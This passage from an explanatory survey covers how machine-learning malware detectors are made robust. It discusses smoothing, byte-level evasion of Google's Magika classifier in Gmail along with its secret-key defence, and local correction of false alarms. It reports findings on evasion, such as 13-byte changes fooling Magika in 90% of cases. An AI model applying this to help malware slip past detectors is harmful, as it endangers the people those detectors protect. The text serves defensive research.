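The certificate may not hold even within that distance. The proof behind the formula assumes noise on every input, but here each measurement receives noise in only about 8% of the versions and keeps its exact value in about 72%. If that value is just below the threshold of a split in a decision tree, a tiny change can push it over the threshold in most of the versions at once and reverse the vote.

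The experiments don't settle the matter either. Giri and colleagues used a program that rewrites malware's instructions without changing what it does. Their unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one, so smoothing had little room to help. The difference was large only when they also disturbed the measurements directly. At the highest level of disturbance, the unprotected detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But those disturbances resembled the ones the smoothed detector was trained on, and they may not correspond to any working program. The malware and the harmless files also came from different sources, and the split between training and test data was random, so both detectors may have relied on shortcuts.

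Other researchers applied smoothing to a file's raw bytes, which ties the guarantee more closely to actual edits. Herzog and colleagues note that these guarantees cover only changes up to a limited size. Gimenez and colleagues consider such limits unrealistic for malware, because nobody looks at the bytes and an attacker has no reason to keep changes small.

### A hardened component in Gmail

A product can also fail because a separate model misidentifies a file's type before the file is scanned for malware. Gmail uses Magika, a neural network from Google, to identify an attachment's type and choose a suitable malware scanner. Google reported that Magika's accuracy allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. But if Magika classifies a PDF as another type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

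Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so a few bytes can have a large effect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes misled it in 90% of cases without changing the files' format. With Gmail's permission, they also successfully sent an altered malicious PDF between their own accounts. That file had to pass several other checks too, so the 90% applies only to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole.

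The researchers had an unusual advantage because Gmail was running the same model that Google had published. They tried several ways to make the private model differ from the published one. Training it on altered files reduced its accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when the changes were up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they were up to 15 bytes.

One method scrambles the input with a secret key before the network reads it, so someone who studies the public model learns little about how the private one will respond. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses many. More rounds would hide more but also destroy patterns that the network needs, and accuracy fell significantly as the number of rounds rose. One round had a small effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

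Changes of 50 bytes fooled the hardened model in only 20% of cases, even though the researchers had trained 512 imitation models to prepare them. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the earlier attack had full access to the deployed model and this one did not. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the secret key, or with enough attempts against the live system, could still succeed. The key makes misleading changes harder to find, but the network is no less sensitive to them and still classifies a file by a small sample of its bytes.

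Google uses this defence in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues accept that publishing Magika may have made attacks easier, but they argue that it also let researchers find a weakness and develop a better defence. They hope their work will encourage more companies to open-source security tools. Their approach suggests a compromise in the dispute over disclosure, in which a company publishes one model and uses a version with a different key itself.

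### Correcting false alarms after release

The methods described so far change a detector before release or replace it for everyone. In *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, Raff, Filar and Holt (2020) proposed letting each customer correct a detector locally. They worked on macros, the small programs inside Microsoft Office documents. Their hardest cases were 58 harmless files, mostly from two widely used financial tools, that successive versions of a commercial detector kept flagging. An exception based on a file's hash stopped working the next time someone saved the document. Changing the detection threshold didn't help either, because the files' scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%.

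Their method makes the smallest change to the detector's weights that fully corrects a reported file:

new w = w + τyx, where τ = (1 − y(w · x)) / ‖x‖²

Here w lists the weights, x the file's features, and y is −1 for a harmless file. The score is w · x, and the detector flags a file as malicious if its score is positive. Suppose the weights are 1 and 1 and a harmless file has feature values 1 and 2. Its score is 3, so the detector wrongly flags it. The formula gives τ = 4/5, the new weights are 0.2 and −0.6, and the file's score becomes −1. Other files with similar features also get lower scores, so one correction can fix many false alarms.

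Without corrections, the neural network flagged 34 of the 58 files. When customers could correct each mistake as it occurred, it made an average of 2.5 mistakes across the set and never more than five. But the corrections lowered the network's scores in general, and the share of malware it caught on a large test set fell from 58% to 28%. Resetting the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% restored the share to 58%, and the network still classified the corrected files as harmless.

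The adjustable network started out detecting less malware than the boosted trees already in use, which caught 99.65% at a similar false positive rate but flagged all 58 hard files. Raff and colleagues therefore suggested switching only the customers who had such false alarms to the network, until a better general model was ready. They reasoned that these customers might otherwise turn off their protection.

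A mistaken correction could teach the detector to accept malware. Raff and colleagues added a check that estimates how much each correction would harm overall accuracy and can block the correction. They did not test whether attackers could imitate the corrected files. That risk seems real if Skylight was right that Cylance's product had learned to trust text from a game after false alarms.

### Which changes each remedy covers

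The remedies address different kinds of change, so a good result for one says little about the others.

| Remedy | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched training data | Differences in the matched attributes | Shortcuts that nobody thought to match |
| Removing near-copies | Accidents shared by many builds of one program | Accidents shared by unrelated programs |
| Splitting by date | Reveals associations that fade over time | Shortcuts that still work in the test period |
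| Monotone detectors, including MalSets | Any amount of added content that might hide malware | Removed or disguised content, and false alarms |
| Training with altered copies | Changes like those in training, without a guarantee | Other kinds of change |
| Smoothing by Giri and colleagues | At best, tiny shifts in EMBER's measurements | Almost all real edits |
| Magika's secret key | Changes prepared on the public model or imitations of it | Direct attacks on the private model, and accidental changes |
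| Local correction | False alarms on files like those already corrected | Other false alarms, and malware that imitates the corrected files |

Research on PDF files shows a trade-off between resisting insertions and resisting deletions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measured the share of 3,461 malicious PDFs whose verdict provably could not change under a given kind of edit. Monotone classifiers did best for insertions. Classifiers trained to withstand both insertions and deletions had strong results for both, and they held up better against attacks that were not limited to particular kinds of edit.

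The strongest guarantees help developers of harmless programs least. Adding a feature to a program can raise a monotone detector's score but never lower it, so an update can still cause a false alarm. Switching compilers removes some strings and byte patterns and adds others, and none of the guarantees described here covers both changes together.
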